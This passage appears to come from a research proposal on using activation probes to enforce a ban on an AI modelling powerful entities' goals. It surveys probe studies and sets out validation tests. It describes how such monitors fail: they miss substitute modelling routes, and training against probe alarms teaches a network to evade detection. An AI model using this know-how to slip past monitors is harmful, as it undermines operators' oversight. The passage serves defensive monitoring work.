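To train a probe, a developer gives the network a set of labelled texts and records its activations for each one. A linear probe learns a weight for every activation and then calculates

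p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

Here the a's are activations, the w's are their weights, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the text has the property in question. Suppose there are two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1. Then z is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is 0.82. A real network has thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same. A non-linear probe is a small neural network, so it can find patterns that a weighted sum can't.

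The developer then tests the probe on texts that weren't in its training data. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A large probe may even be computing the answer itself from simpler information in the activations.

A probe could detect that the network is pursuing a goal, that it represents another entity's goal, or that it represents that entity as powerful. These are easy to confuse. A probe that enforces the draft rule has to detect both the other entity's goal and its power. The network's own goals are irrelevant, because a network with no goals could still predict what a hostile state will do.

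### Detecting a goal of the network's own

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, classify policies by the kind of reward that probably produced them. A dense reward gives feedback in almost every situation. A sparse reward gives it in only a few, so a policy has to look further ahead to do well, and Xu and Rivera treat this as a sign of goal-directedness. One version of their measure is

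G = P(policy | sparse reward) / P(policy | dense reward).

If both kinds of reward are equally likely beforehand and a classifier gives a probability p that the reward was sparse, then G = p / (1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 has G = 4.

Xu and Rivera tried this on copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every token and others on one random token per text. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their activations. Its accuracy was above 70 per cent on copies trained on a different set of problems. It also placed copies with feedback on ten tokens between the two extremes. Another test used a model trained by a common method that gives one signal per text. The classifier labelled this model as sparsely trained with about 66 per cent accuracy.

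A model that received feedback on one word of each maths solution isn't necessarily more goal-directed than one that received feedback on every word. Xu and Rivera's other experiments also give reason for caution. In artificial worlds with ten states, their classifiers could distinguish optimised policies from random ones, but not sparse rewards from dense ones. In a game about a taxi, they scrambled 70 to 80 of each policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the classifier's score for the policy, but the score hardly changed. They suspected that the classifier was measuring how often a policy stayed in one place.

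Arghal and colleagues gave a probe the activations of GPT-OSS-20B as the model moved through grids towards a goal square. They also gave the probe the coordinates of one square, and it had to identify whether that square held the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. A non-linear probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and a linear one 39 per cent. The non-linear probe found between 83 and 99 per cent of the goal squares, but it often labelled their neighbours as goals too. Its best single guess at the goal's position was typically less than two squares off, even on grids of 15 by 15.

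Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. After the model had reasoned about the grid, the probe got the next move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the next move right 42 per cent of the time, but longer plans were easier to read. At that stage, the best probe got the first five moves right 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Making the probe larger didn't consistently improve its results, which suggests that it was reading a plan rather than solving the maze itself.

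The plan is better evidence of a goal than the map is, because the prompt gives the position of the goal square, and a model told to avoid that square would also have to represent it. But the researchers couldn't establish that the model uses what the probes read, including the plan, to choose its moves. When they edited its activations, its choice of moves changed only if they edited every layer at once.

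When Arghal and colleagues offered the model two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. A probe might detect the key in the activations every time, but it wouldn't show whether they represented the key as a goal, as something useful or merely as an object that was present.

### Detecting another entity's beliefs and goals

The most relevant evidence on models of others comes from stories about false beliefs. In a typical story, a director puts a contract in a drawer, and somebody moves it to a safe while she is out. The reader knows about the move, but the director still believes the contract is in the drawer. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used such stories to train probes on two small language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The probes could read both the character's belief and an all-knowing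 reader's belief. Accuracy varied between models and tasks, and was generally higher for the reader's belief.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for models that also process images, in a simple grid world. Many of the model components it tested tracked what the main character believed. The grid world contained little other information, which the paper suggests made the beliefs easier to read.

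The models seem to use these representations. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), changing activations along a probe's learned direction changed how well models did on the stories, including on tasks the probe hadn't been trained on. However, the representation of another person's belief shifted with changes in wording that shouldn't matter, while the representation of the all-knowing reader's view was fairly stable. A modeller's operators might therefore find that a probe works on one phrasing of a question but not on another.

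A character's beliefs are different from her goals. Knowing that the director thinks the contract is in the drawer helps to predict that she will open it, but only if she wants the contract. A developer could test for goals with stories in which two characters believe the same things but want different ones. For example, two directors learn that a rival has cut its prices, and one wants to protect the firm's market share while the other wants to protect this year's profit. If a probe on the network can distinguish the two directors in new stories that never state the aim outright, the network probably represents the director's goal.

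An assistant's representation of its own user is another place to look, and the most important one if the ban is meant to prevent manipulation of operators. Arghal and colleagues cite findings that probes can often read attributes of a prompt from a single layer, but that changing a model's behaviour requires edits across many layers. If this also holds for a user's goals, operators could use a probe to detect when the modeller represents them in too much detail, but deleting the representation would be much harder.

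### Detecting that the entity is powerful

The belief experiments don't show that a network also represents how powerful a character is. Xu and Rivera's results are more relevant to power. In their small worlds, the classifier rated a policy more highly if it kept more states within reach, which is related to POWER, a measure of options. But this is the reach of the policy itself, not the power of something the network is modelling. Anyone who needs a probe for power would have to train one on the specialists' list and show that it works.

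Fame would be hard to separate from power. Networks are trained on far more text about well-known entities, and many powerful entities are well known, so a probe could score highly by detecting how familiar a name is. The training examples should therefore include famous entities with little power, such as a retired footballer, and powerful entities that few people have heard of, such as a private trading company.

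A probe for goals and a probe for powerful entities could each be accurate and still give the wrong answer together. Suppose the modeller is predicting when a commuter will leave home on the day of a general strike. The first probe detects the commuter's goal of getting to work, and the second detects the government, which the text mentions. The draft rule allows this prediction because it isn't about the government's choices. The probes have to establish that the goal and the power belong to the same entity.

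### Whether there is anything to find

Rajcic and Søgaard object to probes for goals as well as to measures based on behaviour. They argue that two systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, and that one system may have several ways of pursuing it. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and tested whether a probe could identify a network's task from its weights. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance.

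This is good evidence against assuming that a probe will transfer between networks. It is weaker evidence against a probe for a particular modeller, because that probe would read one network's activations as it processes different texts. The belief experiments did this successfully. But a single network could still use several implementations. The modeller might predict a steelmaker from its past habits in one conversation and by simulating its directors in another, and a probe trained on one method could miss the other.

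Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the system that has it. A mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese internally. This is a serious problem for a ban. A modeller might know a rival bidder only as account 4471, which always raises its offer when challenged. If the account belongs to a powerful AI system but the modeller doesn't know that, no probe could read that fact from the modeller's activations. People would have to check the accounts the modeller deals with against the specialists' list.

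### Checking the probe

A developer should write down the labels before training the probe, or there will be a temptation to adjust the definition to fit whatever the probe detects. The developer should then keep back whole kinds of entity, and not only individual examples. Suppose a probe trained on companies and AI systems produces these invented results:

| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Companies that weren't in the training examples | 95% |
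| States, none of which were in the training examples | 58% |
| Pairs of similar firms on either side of the power threshold | 61% |
| Harmless questions about steel statistics | 40% |

The probe scored 95 per cent, but it has mostly learned to recognise companies. It does only slightly better than guessing on states and on firms near the threshold. It also wrongly flags 60 per cent of the questions about steel statistics, which suggests that it is detecting the topic.

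Borderline cases should come in pairs that differ in one condition. One pair could describe the frozen AI that will wipe the modeller's backups, with and without developers who can still revise it. Another could describe an existing state and a former one with a similar foreign policy. If the draft rule gives different verdicts on the two cases in a pair but the probe's output is the same, the probe isn't tracking that condition.

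To check whether the probe detects only the topic, the developer can test it on pairs of questions about the same subject. For example, one question could ask how often indebted steelmakers fail, and the other whether a particular steelmaker would default if its bank refused to extend its loan. A working probe should respond only to the second question, and should do so in several wordings, because representations of others' beliefs can be fragile. The developer should also train a simple classifier on the words of the questions alone, since reading the activations adds nothing if that classifier does as well as the probe.

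A probe also has to detect substitute ways of modelling a powerful agent. To test this, someone other than the modeller can ask the network to predict a covered firm's past decisions, taken from records the network hasn't seen, and monitor the probe as it answers. If the network predicts 90 per cent of the decisions correctly and the probe detects nothing, the network has a way of modelling the firm that the probe misses.

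There are too few states to show that a probe rarely misses one. To be 95 per cent confident that a probe misses fewer than one covered entity in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent cases without a miss. The world has only about 200 states, and even if each were an independent test, a perfect score on all of them would only show that the miss rate is below about 1.5 per cent. Thousands of texts about the same few governments wouldn't solve this, because a probe that misses a government in one text will probably miss it in others.

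Like the separate checker for programs, a probe can return a single yes or no without working out what an entity would demand. But it can respond only after the network has begun to represent the entity. By then, the operators may still be able to block an output that gives in to a threat, but it may be too late to prevent mindcrime.

The developer should repeat these tests after every round of training, because training may change how the network stores the same information. The developer also shouldn't use the probe's alarms as a training signal. That would reward the network for any change that stops the alarms, including one that leaves its predictions of the steelmaker as accurate as before.
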